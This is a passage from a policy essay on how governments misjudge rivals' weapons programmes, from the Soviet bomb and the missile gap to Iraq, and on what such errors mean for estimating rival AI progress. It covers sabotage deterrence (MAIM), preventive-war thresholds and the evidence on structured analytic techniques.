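This could change. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a secret system used only inside a project is harder to monitor than a released one, and suggests using spies, leaks, whistleblowers and interviews to learn about such systems. A government that tried all of these and found nothing would have to decide, as in 2002, whether the programme did not exist or was well hidden.

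Belfield suggests watching for top researchers who "go dark" and stop publishing. This would be evidence of a secret project, but often weak evidence, because researchers also stop publishing when their employer wants to protect its methods from competitors. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that B has a secret project, and that B's best researchers would be three times as likely to stop publishing if it did. If the researchers then stop, the chance rises to about 14 per cent, which is a reason to look more closely.

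The analysts could still become too confident by counting the same evidence more than once. If they treated the continuing silence as new evidence in each of the next two months, they would raise their estimate from 14 to 59 per cent.

### Politicization and companies with a stake

The US Air Force had expert knowledge of missiles and much to gain from high estimates of the Soviet force. Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, where much of the lobbying about a race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats, though they accept that some of the lobbyists believe what they say. Hastings-Woodhouse wants any government AGI project to separate the people who track rivals from those who build the system, because the builders could use exaggerated reports to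 justify going faster.

Governments may depend on people with a stake in the estimate even more than they did in the 1950s, though this too is an inference. The CIA could check the Air Force's bomber forecast against the tail numbers of Soviet bombers. But the people who best understand automated AI research work for the companies doing it, so an intelligence agency may have to ask OpenAI or Anthropic what signs to look for in China.

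Commercial and political interests could bias estimates of China's AI progress in either direction. A company that wants lighter regulation benefits if China seems close behind, and a chipmaker that wants export licences benefits if officials believe China can manage without its chips. But President Donald Trump insists that the United States is "leading China, and all others", which could discourage analysts from reporting that it had lost its lead. An estimate that serves someone's interests may still be correct.

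Belfield also warns that secrecy can prolong a false belief that there is a race. The physicist Joseph Rotblat learned in late 1944 that there was no German bomb programme to deter, and he left the Manhattan Project. Officials threatened him with deportation to stop him from revealing his reasons. However, a reader of Belfield's post pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information, so secrecy cannot fully explain why they stayed.

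### Public products, private research

One objection to the comparison is that much AI work is commercial and public, whereas the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes were military secrets. Rendall and colleagues also see less secrecy in AI than in the nuclear arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that scholars tend not to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon, though they agree that it could include an arms race in military uses of AI.

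Governments should therefore make fewer mistakes about whether a rival has an AI industry and what its products can do. They will get less help in judging a rival's automated research, because Kreps and colleagues' collection says the important progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. Kreps adds that commercial developers' aims and timetables can differ from those of their governments. Spying on a rival's ministries will not reveal how far its companies have got if the ministers do not know themselves.

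Public evidence is also useless if nobody reads it, as the neglect of Soviet physics journals and of DeepSeek's paper on V3 showed.

Even when AI work is done openly, it can be hard to tell whether its purpose is military. According to the collection's editors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, whereas nuclear technology has distinctive facilities. Western analysts had the same trouble telling Soviet biological weapons work from civilian research.

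### Counting missiles and measuring a rate

Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". But in the 1950s the agencies could not count Soviet missiles either. They forecast the numbers from assumed production rates, which were wrong. Once satellites had photographed enough of the country, the agencies could check their forecasts by counting launchers, but photographs will not show how fast a rival's AI is improving.

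To tell whether improvement is speeding up, analysts need at least three measurements, and the errors combine. Let x₀, x₁ and x₂ be measurements of B's software a year apart, expressed in doublings. The change in the annual rate is

x₂ − 2x₁ + x₀

If the measurement errors are independent, the typical error in the change of rate is √(1² + 2² + 1²), or about 2.4, times the error in one measurement. If A's analysts are typically wrong by 10 per cent, or 0.14 of a doubling, in each measurement, their typical error in the change of rate is 0.34 of a doubling.

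In the model, the runaway developer goes from 1 doubling in the first year to 1.16 in the second, while the slowing developer goes from 1 to 0.88. The two changes differ by 0.28 of a doubling, which is smaller than the analysts' error. So after two years, even measurements accurate to within 10 per cent would not reliably show which path B was on.

Theory does not narrow the range of forecasts much. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that AI adds to scientific progress but that further progress takes more and more research. It says the balance between these two effects is very hard to forecast, particularly when AI helps to improve itself. In the 2025 collection, Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. In the next chapter, Miles Brundage expects that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable task that can be done on a computer, and do it better and more cheaply than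 people. Their definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

The comparison with the Cold War is more worrying because a rate is hard to measure, so analysts would have to rely on assumptions even more than Cold War analysts did.

### No decisive test

Graylin argues that AI development has no clear finish line or single threshold, so nothing like the radioactive dust of 1949 is likely to correct an estimate of a rival's AI.

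This separates AI from the Soviet bomb more than from the missile gap or Iraq. In 1961 the agencies needed photographs of more than half the likely missile areas before they abandoned their high estimates, and in Iraq an American-led team had to search a conquered country. AI would be harder still to search for. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but would find no physical trace in a data centre of whether the chips had done permitted or prohibited work.

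Without a decisive test to show whether they were right about a rival's AI, analysts would also have fewer chances to learn from mistakes and could keep making the same ones. American forecasts of which countries would seek nuclear weapons improved in the 1960s, after several earlier ones had clearly failed.

### Years then, months now

The belief in a missile gap lasted almost four years, from the special estimate of December 1957 to the satellite evidence of September 1961. The table shows how far the two developers in the model would get if a government took that long to correct its estimate. Both initially take 12 months to double their software.

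| Wrong estimate | Time before correction | Slowing developer | Runaway developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bomb, October 1946 to September 1949 | 35 months | 6 times better | 11 times better |
| Missile gap, December 1957 to September 1961 | 45 months | 9 times better | 28 times better |
| Iraq, October 2002 to the WMD Commission's report of March 2005 | 29 months | 5 times better | 7 times better |

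The multiples are illustrative, and a faster first doubling would make them larger. On these figures, if a government corrected its view of a runaway rival as slowly as it corrected the missile gap, its estimate would be out of date by a factor of nearly 28. Cold War analysts could usually treat last year's estimate as a rough guide to this year's force, but an AI estimate that was accurate when an agency began writing it might be badly wrong by the time ministers read it.

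A good estimate of a rival's compute will stay accurate for longer than one of its software, because data centres and chip factories take years to build. A false claim that a rival is six months from runaway AI should look doubtful within a year, unless analysts attribute the missing evidence to concealment.

Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is the ambiguous one before AGI arrives, so she concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals could follow one another's progress through published tests, compute figures and descriptions of models. Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed is itself a danger, because competing developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on developers staying open as the race gets faster, and Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that they may not.

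### A small and mostly American sample

Another reader objected that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and mentioned contrary ones only briefly. Belfield answered that he meant to offer a cautionary tale, not to establish a pattern. He sees some reasons to expect overestimates, such as paranoia, risk aversion and the arms industry's wish for funding, but he says how often overestimates occur is an open question.

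The same objection applies to the Soviet bomb, the bomber and missile gaps, and Iraq, which are all famous American failures. The six great-power cases in the wider record split evenly between overestimates and underestimates. Even if those cases were independent, which they are not, they would be statistically compatible with a true share of overestimates anywhere from about 12 to 88 per cent.

Other governments seem to have made similar errors. Belfield cites the Soviet belief that the Americans were cheating on the biological weapons ban, a belief that helped to motivate the Soviet programme. A reader adds that Japan supposedly began a biological programme before the Second World War because Western writing about the dangers of such weapons led it to think that Western countries had them. Belfield tentatively offers the race to build Dreadnought battleships in the early 1900s as a case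 in which governments judged their rivals correctly. These cases are too few and too briefly described to show how often such errors occur.

Having few historical cases is less of a problem for claims about causes. Mirror-imaging is likely with AI because outsiders know little about what Chinese leaders have decided, and that would be true even if the error of 1949 were a one-off. One reliable account of those decisions would do more to overturn this conclusion than ten more Cold War cases.

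## How errors in the estimate turn into decisions

Several of the old errors would probably recur with AI, but a wrong estimate does harm only if it changes what a government does. It can lead to a false alarm, in which the government acts on a danger that does not exist, or a miss, in which it fails to act on a real one. Acting on weaker evidence means fewer misses but more false alarms, so a government has to decide which error it fears more.

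### The probability at which to act

Let p be the probability that a rival's programme is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each compared with what the right choice would have cost. If the government acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p)F. If it waits, its expected loss is pM. Acting is better when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

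p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real danger would do as much harm as acting on a false alarm, the government should act once the danger is more likely than not. The more harm a miss would do, the lower the threshold for acting.

In an invented example, country A's analysts think there is a 5 per cent chance that country B is close to runaway AI self-improvement. They watch for a warning sign that would appear in 80 per cent of cases where B is close and 20 per cent of cases where it is not. Seeing the sign raises the probability from 5 to 17 per cent, while not seeing it lowers the probability to 1.3 per cent.

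| Assumed cost of a miss | Threshold | No warning (1.3 per cent) | Warning (17 per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times a false alarm | 20 per cent | Wait | Wait |
| 10 times | 9 per cent | Wait | Act |
| 100 times | 1 per cent | Act | Act |

Two ministers who accept the same warning will disagree about whether to act if one thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm and the other thinks it is ten times as bad. The warning affects a minister's decision only if the minister thinks a miss is between about 5 and 76 times as bad as a false alarm.

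Worst-case estimating counts the fear of a miss twice, once in the estimate and again in the threshold for acting. If A's analysts believe the probability is 17 per cent but report 25, a minister with a threshold of 20 per cent will act, although that threshold already allows for a miss being worse than a false alarm.

The harm counted for a false alarm must also include the rival's response. Suppose a false alarm does A harm F and a miss does ten times as much, but A has forgotten that B would retaliate for any attack, which would do A another 2F of harm. A false alarm now does 3F of harm, and a miss does only 8F more than attacking, because waiting avoids the retaliation. The threshold for attacking rises from 9 to 27 per cent, and A should wait. Even without retaliation, the threshold would double to 18 per cent if the attack had only an even chance of stopping B's programme, since A would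 suffer the full harm of attacking for half the benefit.

### What followed the historical errors

In January 1950, four months after announcing the Soviet atomic test, President Truman ordered work to continue on the hydrogen bomb. That April, American officials completed NSC 68, a report that called for massive military spending. Burr describes the Soviet bomb as "one of the stimuli" for the report. The large budgets came only after North Korea invaded the South in June, and historians doubt that Congress would have approved them otherwise. Burr adds that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion.

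These were mainly responses to the bomb itself, which the Soviets would have had even if the CIA had predicted its date correctly. The CIA's error probably added to the shock. In October 1949 the US Air Force judged that Soviet bombers could already carry atomic weapons to the north-western United States and return, but the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons even at the end of 1951.

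The missile gap affected American decisions less directly than one might expect. President Kennedy's government learned in September 1961 that the Soviets had very few intercontinental missiles, but still went on to deploy more than 1,000 of its own. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. Historians also point to pressure from Congress and the Air Force, which wanted far more missiles. If the Soviet build-up later in the 1960s was partly a response to the American one, the false alarm added to the Soviet arsenal as well as to American spending on missiles.

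The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, and its main public reason was weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. But many historians think President Bush had more or less decided on war before the October 2002 estimate, which may have done more to persuade Congress than him.

A more honest estimate might not have prevented the invasion. If the analysts had put the chance of a large Iraqi arsenal at 30 per cent, a government willing to invade at 10 per cent would still have invaded. American leaders also expected a much shorter and cheaper war than they got, so they badly underestimated the harm of invading on a false alarm. That error mattered at least as much as the one about weapons, and the estimate did not address it.

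### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should prepare to act against a rival's AI programme. It expects states to disable any rival project that seems likely to produce superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. If the rival controlled such a system, it could dominate everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger. Other states would have a reason to stop the project in either case, and the fear of sabotage might deter the rival from starting. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

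*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks to secretly corrupting a rival's models, and finally to destroying its data centres or chip supply. Under this approach, a state would start with the milder steps and make clear that it was willing to go further.

The name MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction) deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But a country that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened, while a country that sabotages an AI project has to act on an estimate, before the danger arrives. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this difference in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

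A project can cause a crisis even if it fails. In one outcome that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider, an American project starts automated AI research and keeps control of it, but produces neither superintelligence nor a new weapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt as a severe escalation.

### Can states see enough?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states cannot observe one another's progress well enough for MAIM to work. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service, mistake this for an attempt to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might watch the chips closely and miss a new model architecture that mattered more.

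Arnold also thinks a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can report it, and that the services would struggle to follow dozens of laboratories at once. More spying might not help, because the agents who find out how far a rival has got can also steal its methods, and the rival could not easily tell which they had come to do.

The threat of sabotage would also give a country a reason to make its AI look worse than it is. Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force to make the Americans fear it, but under MAIM a leader with a promising AI project would do better to hide it. Arnold expects disinformation for this purpose. Analysts who knew this would have good reason to distrust reassuring evidence, and could easily repeat the 2002 mistake about Iraq's weapons.

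Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say states would consider sabotage anyway, so it is better to agree on warnings, inspections and a series of limited steps than to leave each state to guess. They also cite projections that automated research would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the critics they answer, thinks it might take only days or weeks.

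"Superintelligence Strategy" is right that the danger would exist without mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), and that a false alarm does less harm when the response is limited. A cyberattack that delays a project for a month can be justified on weaker evidence than a missile strike on a data centre. But an open threat of sabotage could encourage rivals to hide their work, making it harder to monitor. The paper's clearest red line is fully autonomous AI research by a huge number of AI systems, which from outside looks much like any other use of chips. Even if that process took a year, there would be little time to respond if outsiders needed most of the year to notice it.

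MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that destroying a rogue data centre can prevent smarter-than-human AI only if there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. Inspections might make that possible, but then the scheme depends on the rivals cooperating. Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage would persuade the rivals to accept inspections.

Another objection is that the threat might not deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its programme whether it gives in or suffers the attack, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting the project would be expensive and slow it down, and that a state that ignored repeated warnings would reveal its intentions. That inference could be wrong, since Saddam Hussein defied inspectors for years to hide his weakness.

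In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that MAIM would also require rivals to share some basic beliefs about AI, and that there may always be someone who does not share them. They add that better chips and algorithms would probably make the arrangement temporary. A state that could not carry out effective cyberattacks might see few alternatives to more violent attacks.

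### When better information makes war more likely

A rival usually has several doubts before it attacks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a country that fears the United States will gain a decisive advantage from AI. It may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, or that the Americans would use it to threaten the country's survival. Patell and Guest think these doubts could keep the country from starting a preventive war, meaning a war to stop a rival from becoming too strong.

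Suppose, for illustration, that the country gives each of the three a 50 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true. The chance that all three are true is then 12.5 per cent. If its threshold for attacking is 20 per cent, it waits. If a spy then proves that the Americans are on track, the probability rises to 25 per cent, and the country attacks because its estimate has become more accurate.

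The United States could bring the figure back to 12.5 per cent by halving the country's fear that it would use the advantage. Patell and Guest discuss ways it might do this, such as making public commitments that would be damaging to break. But damage that seems serious today may seem trivial to a government with overwhelming power, and a promise by today's leaders does not determine what their successors will want.

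The Americans would also have to reassure rivals about private companies. Patell and Guest quote a study of how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that played the board game Go at a superhuman level. The researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese leaders think the same way, they may mistake a commercial project for a government one.

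Experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research, and doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. Leaders may never have such clear evidence, so they would probably have to decide based on much weaker evidence.

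Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of factors that could tempt states to attack. According to the newsletter Import AI, related work from RAND raises an awkward choice: experts could tell policymakers how much powerful AI might change the world, which could make an attack more likely, or say less and leave them unprepared. Policymakers who learn more about the stakes may raise their estimate of M in the threshold without learning anything new about the rival.

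### When both sides are wrong

The risk of a mistaken attack is greater when two rivals are assessing each other. Suppose neither A nor B is close to runaway AI, but each has a threshold of 9 per cent for attacking and assesses the other once a year using the warning sign from the first example. Each starts again from 5 per cent every year, because the other may have made progress. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one attacks on a false alarm is 36 per cent in the first year and 89 per cent over five years. The chance would be higher with more countries.

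Two countries, A and B, could even fight without misjudging each other's AI. A may know that B has no dangerous project, but believe that B wrongly suspects A of having one and is about to attack. A then has a reason to attack first. If B knows that A is thinking this way, it has a reason to attack sooner. Arnold calls this a preemptive spiral. Rendall and colleagues add that secret cyberattacks could leave a country weaker than it knows, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win.

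Mutual overestimates can also cause a disaster without an attack. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players deciding when to deploy AI that might cause a catastrophe for both. Tan finds that once the race is under way, the prospect of even a very large catastrophe does not restrain them, contrary to a common assumption. Each player faces the same catastrophe whichever of them deploys, so the risk cancels out and each decides based only on the advantage of being first.

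The result depends on the rival going ahead anyway. Suppose, as a simplified example, that deploying an unsafe system gives A an advantage worth 5 but carries a 10 per cent risk of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100. A's expected loss is 10. If A is certain that B will deploy a similar system, A cannot avoid this loss by waiting, so it deploys. If A thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that B will deploy, waiting reduces A's expected loss by 8, which is more than the advantage of 5, so A waits.

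In this example, each country deploys whenever it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. If both put the chance at 90 per cent, both will deploy, even though they would have waited at 20 per cent. Each will then think its estimate was right. The example assumes that the risk is the same whoever deploys. Tan assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, which Patell and Guest consider far from certain.

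More openness would correct some of these errors but might make others more dangerous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites work by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make a catastrophe more likely because competitors spend less on safety. This complicates Sarah Kreps's argument that rivals would be safer if they could follow each other's progress. Openness may prevent an attack based on a false alarm but also encourage a country that learns it is slightly behind to take more risks.

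A government can also reduce the harm a miss would do, which gives it less reason to act on a doubtful warning. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military capabilities, however fast AI develops. In the first example, if such preparations cut the harm from a miss from ten times that of a false alarm to four times, the threshold would rise from 9 to 20 per cent, and A would wait after a warning that would otherwise have led it to attack.

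## Methods for reducing estimation errors and the evidence for them

Preparation can reduce the harm from a wrong estimate, but governments have also tried to make estimates more accurate. After the intelligence failures over the 11 September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, Congress passed a 2004 law requiring American agencies to use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures for writing out and checking an argument. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also issued standards for how analysts should express uncertainty.

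| Method | Error it targets | What it cannot do without evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Listing key assumptions | Mirror-imaging, or treating a scarce input as a ceiling | Show which assumption is false |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses | Fixing on one explanation, as with Iraq's tubes | Separate explanations that predict the same observations |
| Recorded dissents | False unanimity | Show which side is right |
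| Numerical probabilities | Worst-case estimating and layering | Make a guess more reliable |
| Calibration training | Overconfidence | Tell analysts anything about the rival |
| A separate unit for assessing rivals | Politicization | See inside the rival's laboratories |

It is less clear how well these methods work. RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found in 2016 that the agencies were strongly promoting the techniques but had done little to test them.

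### Listing key assumptions

To check their key assumptions, analysts list everything that must be true for their conclusion to hold. For each item, they ask why they believe it, what would show it is false, and how the conclusion would then change. Gustafson recommends such techniques in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* to counter predictable habits of mind, such as clinging to a first estimate after new evidence arrives.

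A check of this kind might have helped the analysts studying the Soviet bomb programme. They would have listed the assumption that the Soviets had little more uranium ore than prewar surveys showed, and the calcium orders were a good reason to doubt it.

But a list does not help if nobody acts on it. American agencies listed their main assumption about Saddam Hussein in 1993 but never tested it. Kerr and colleagues describe a similar case from about the time of the October 2002 estimate, when the CIA director's centre for weapons intelligence published a detailed brief on what analysts still needed to learn about Iraq's programmes. The brief revealed large gaps in their knowledge, but the gaps did not make anyone doubt that the programmes existed. Analysts might do better if they had to name an observation that would overturn each assumption, and a date by which to look for it.

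Analysts can test some assumptions about AI in this way. If they assume that only enormous models can automate AI research, they can ask domestic developers to try it with small ones. The return to research is much harder to test. In the model of self-improvement, a fairly small difference in that return separates slowing progress from runaway progress. Analysts can report both results to show readers how much depends on the assumption, but they may have no way to find out which is right.

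### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop analysts from looking only for evidence that supports their favourite explanation. Analysts using the method draw a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each item of evidence, and score how well each item fits each explanation. They remove items that fit every explanation equally well, then add up only the evidence against each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as most likely.

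The invented scores below show how the method might have worked for Iraq's aluminium tubes. A zero means the evidence does not count against the explanation.

| Evidence | Centrifuges | Rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually precise finish | 0 | −1 |
| Same dimensions and alloy as a declared Iraqi rocket | −1 | 0 |
| Walls too thick for a good centrifuge | −1 | 0 |
| An order large enough for 100,000 centrifuges | −1 | 0 |
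| Total | −3 | −1 |

The method favours rockets, and it would at least have made analysts consider them. But the result depends on what analysts put in the table, and the Army's rocket analysts, who did not know the Iraqi rocket's dimensions, would have left out one of the most useful rows of evidence.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. They randomly assigned half to receive training in the method and use it, and let the others work as they liked. All 50 then judged which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. If the traits are independent, the most likely tribe has a probability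 of 46 per cent.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose that tribe, as did eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer. If they had all guessed, about a quarter would have chosen it. Training did make analysts more careful in one useful way, as 15 of them checked whether their conclusion would survive a change in assumptions, compared with one untrained analyst. But only three trained analysts used the tribes' shares of the population, or base rates, compared with 13 untrained analysts. The method gives no guidance on using base rates.

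Only five of the trained analysts relied solely on the evidence against each explanation, as Heuer intended, so the experiment is better evidence about the method as practised than about the method followed exactly. The groups were also so small that the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Dhami and colleagues cite an earlier study of 24 people in which the method reduced bias among those with no experience of analysis, but not among those with some. *Teaching Structured Analytic Techniques across Nations* (2025) adds that agencies teach the techniques differently, which research on their effectiveness often overlooks.

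Ignoring base rates could be a serious mistake when judging AI progress. Suppose the largest developer in country B stops hiring researchers and stops releasing models. Country A's analysts consider three explanations and give each a probability before and after seeing these two signs.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of both signs if it is true | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
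| AI has taken over the developer's research | 5 per cent | 60 per cent | 17 per cent |
| The developer is short of money or chips | 55 per cent | 20 per cent | 61 per cent |
| The developer is hiding its methods from competitors | 40 per cent | 10 per cent | 22 per cent |

Heuer's method could easily rank automated research first, because neither sign counts against it. A shortage is much more likely according to the probabilities, although a 17 per cent chance of automated research may still justify some action.

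The method can also discard useful negative evidence. A search that finds nothing is consistent with both a hidden programme and no programme, so analysts may remove it from the table, even though many such searches together can be strong evidence that there is no programme.

### Recorded dissents

American intelligence estimates have long included dissents, and the dissenters' record is mixed. The Army and Navy were closer to the truth about Soviet missiles than the other agencies in August 1960, and the State Department was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002. But the Air Force's dissent from the September 1961 missile forecast was badly wrong, so a minister could not rely on siding with the dissenters.

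Dissents are still useful because they show readers that the evidence allows more than one answer. They would be more useful if agencies also recorded disagreements about the evidence. In 2002, a count of the agencies for and against would have missed the Energy Department's objection to the aluminium tubes as evidence, because the department still accepted the conclusion. In July 1948 there was no dissent to record, because the agencies all agreed on the wrong date for the Soviet bomb.

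People inside a secret AI project may need protection before they will dissent. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel for technical staff who are worried about safety. Someone else would raise the complaint so that the dissenter stays anonymous, and the project would have to resolve it. The same channel could serve an engineer who thinks the project's leaders are exaggerating a rival's progress.

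### Probabilities and confidence levels

Stating probabilities as numbers makes it harder for analysts to present the worst case as the most likely one, or to forget the uncertainty of one judgment when basing another on it. ODNI's probability ranges for words such as "likely" have some of the same benefits. Numbers also let an agency check later how accurate its estimates were, which it cannot do if its analysts write only that something "might" happen.

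Putting a number on a judgment does not make it more accurate. Friedman asked some officials to answer in words from an American intelligence scale and others in percentages, and both groups were overconfident. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32 per cent of the time.

A confidence level indicates how much a probability estimate might change if better evidence arrived. Suppose A's analysts think there is a 17 per cent chance that B is close to runaway AI self-improvement, but have low confidence because they have no source inside B's laboratories. If a spy could report within a month, the minister may do better to wait. If no better evidence is likely to arrive, the minister has to decide using the 17 per cent estimate.

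### How overconfident officials are

Friedman's study covered 1,894 officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, nearly three-quarters of them serving in the armed forces. They were attending military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States, or NATO's own college, between 2015 and 2023. Each official was given 30 to 40 statements, such as that NATO's members spent more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgments.

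Statements that officials gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true only 57 per cent of the time, and those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Overconfidence can therefore cause misses as well as false alarms. A minister who would act on a danger with a 20 per cent chance of being real would wait if officials put the chance at 10 per cent. But if statements given that estimate are true 32 per cent of the time, he should act.

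Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of

(p − x)²

where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores exactly 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.25. They were not ignorant, since they tended to give higher probabilities to statements that were true, but their excessive certainty more than cancelled out what they knew.

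The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they read. In part of the study, Friedman asked some officials, for example, how likely it was that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and asked others how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 questions the sum averaged 110 per cent. A minister who asks whether B is close to runaway AI may get a more alarming answer than one who asks whether B is still far from it. An agency could guard against this by asking half of its analysts the question one way and half the other way.

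These were quick answers to a survey, and an estimate that many analysts discuss for months may be better or worse. Friedman contrasts the results with David Mandel and Alan Barnes's study of 1,514 real forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat. Those forecasts were underconfident, meaning that the analysts could safely have given more extreme probabilities. The findings are compatible because the survey tested the intuitions of many kinds of official on many subjects, while Mandel and Barnes studied the considered work of specialists in one office.

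### Calibration training

Forecasters are well calibrated if events to which they give a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. In the usual training, people make many judgments, learn how they did, and are tested again.

Friedman could survey each group only once, so he tried a simpler method. Before the survey, some officials, chosen at random, spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and that nearly all of them would have done better with less certainty. These officials scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

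The effect is impressive for two minutes' reading, but the trained officials still did worse on average than they would have by answering 50 per cent to every question. Friedman also did not test whether the effect lasted. The same advice would probably have made the Canadian forecasts worse, because those analysts were already too cautious. An agency should therefore measure its analysts' accuracy before trying to correct them.

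*Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) recommends adding forecasting methods to analysts' existing techniques. For AI, analysts could practise on questions whose answers will soon be known, such as whether a rival's next model will beat a given score within six months. This would show whether they are generally overconfident, but not whether they can judge the rival's unreleased systems, because they may never learn the right answers about those. A well-calibrated analyst with no evidence would fall back on the base rate, but there is none for runaway AI because no confirmed case exists.

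### Using developers' expertise

A government can also consult experts outside the AI companies, which have a stake in the estimate. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking to CAISI and to independent groups such as METR and Redwood Research for a board to oversee the safety of a government AI project. General experience in AI may not be enough, since many researchers informally polled at a leading research conference did not know the term "artificial general intelligence".

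Technical experts also need colleagues who understand the rival. Kerr and colleagues found that specialists in weapons technology did most of the analysis of Iraq's programmes, and that people with broader knowledge of the country did not review it. The specialists were wrong, while analysts of Iraq's politics and society were largely right about what would follow Saddam's fall. The agencies made little attempt to combine their work. Similarly, an engineer may be able to judge whether a Chinese company could automate its research without knowing whether the country's leaders want it to.

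A government can use developers' knowledge without adopting their interests by asking them only the questions they are best placed to answer. In the example of the developer that stops hiring, A's government could ask engineers how likely a company would be to stop hiring if AI had taken over its research. Its own analysts would estimate how likely each explanation was before taking the halt in hiring into account, then combine their estimates with the engineers' answers. If the engineers did not know what B's developer had done, they would find it harder to influence the conclusion. The government could also question several companies separately and compare their replies.

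This would not remove errors that all the companies share. If none of them has experienced runaway self-improvement, their engineers can only guess what it would look like from outside. They may also assume that a rival will find the work as hard as they did, as General Groves assumed of the Soviets. But ignoring experts has risks too, and some historians blame the exclusion of independent scientists for the misjudgment of the Soviet bomb programme in 1949.

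### A separate unit for assessing rivals

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the people who track rivals apart from those who build a government AGI system, partly in response to the Manhattan Project. Some of that project's scientists later believed that false estimates of German and Soviet progress had made it less cautious.

The trackers would have their own division, perhaps within the Defense Department, and would focus on China. They would monitor data centres' power use, chip smuggling, and the most important companies and researchers. They would also plan for crises, such as a rival threatening war or stealing the American system.

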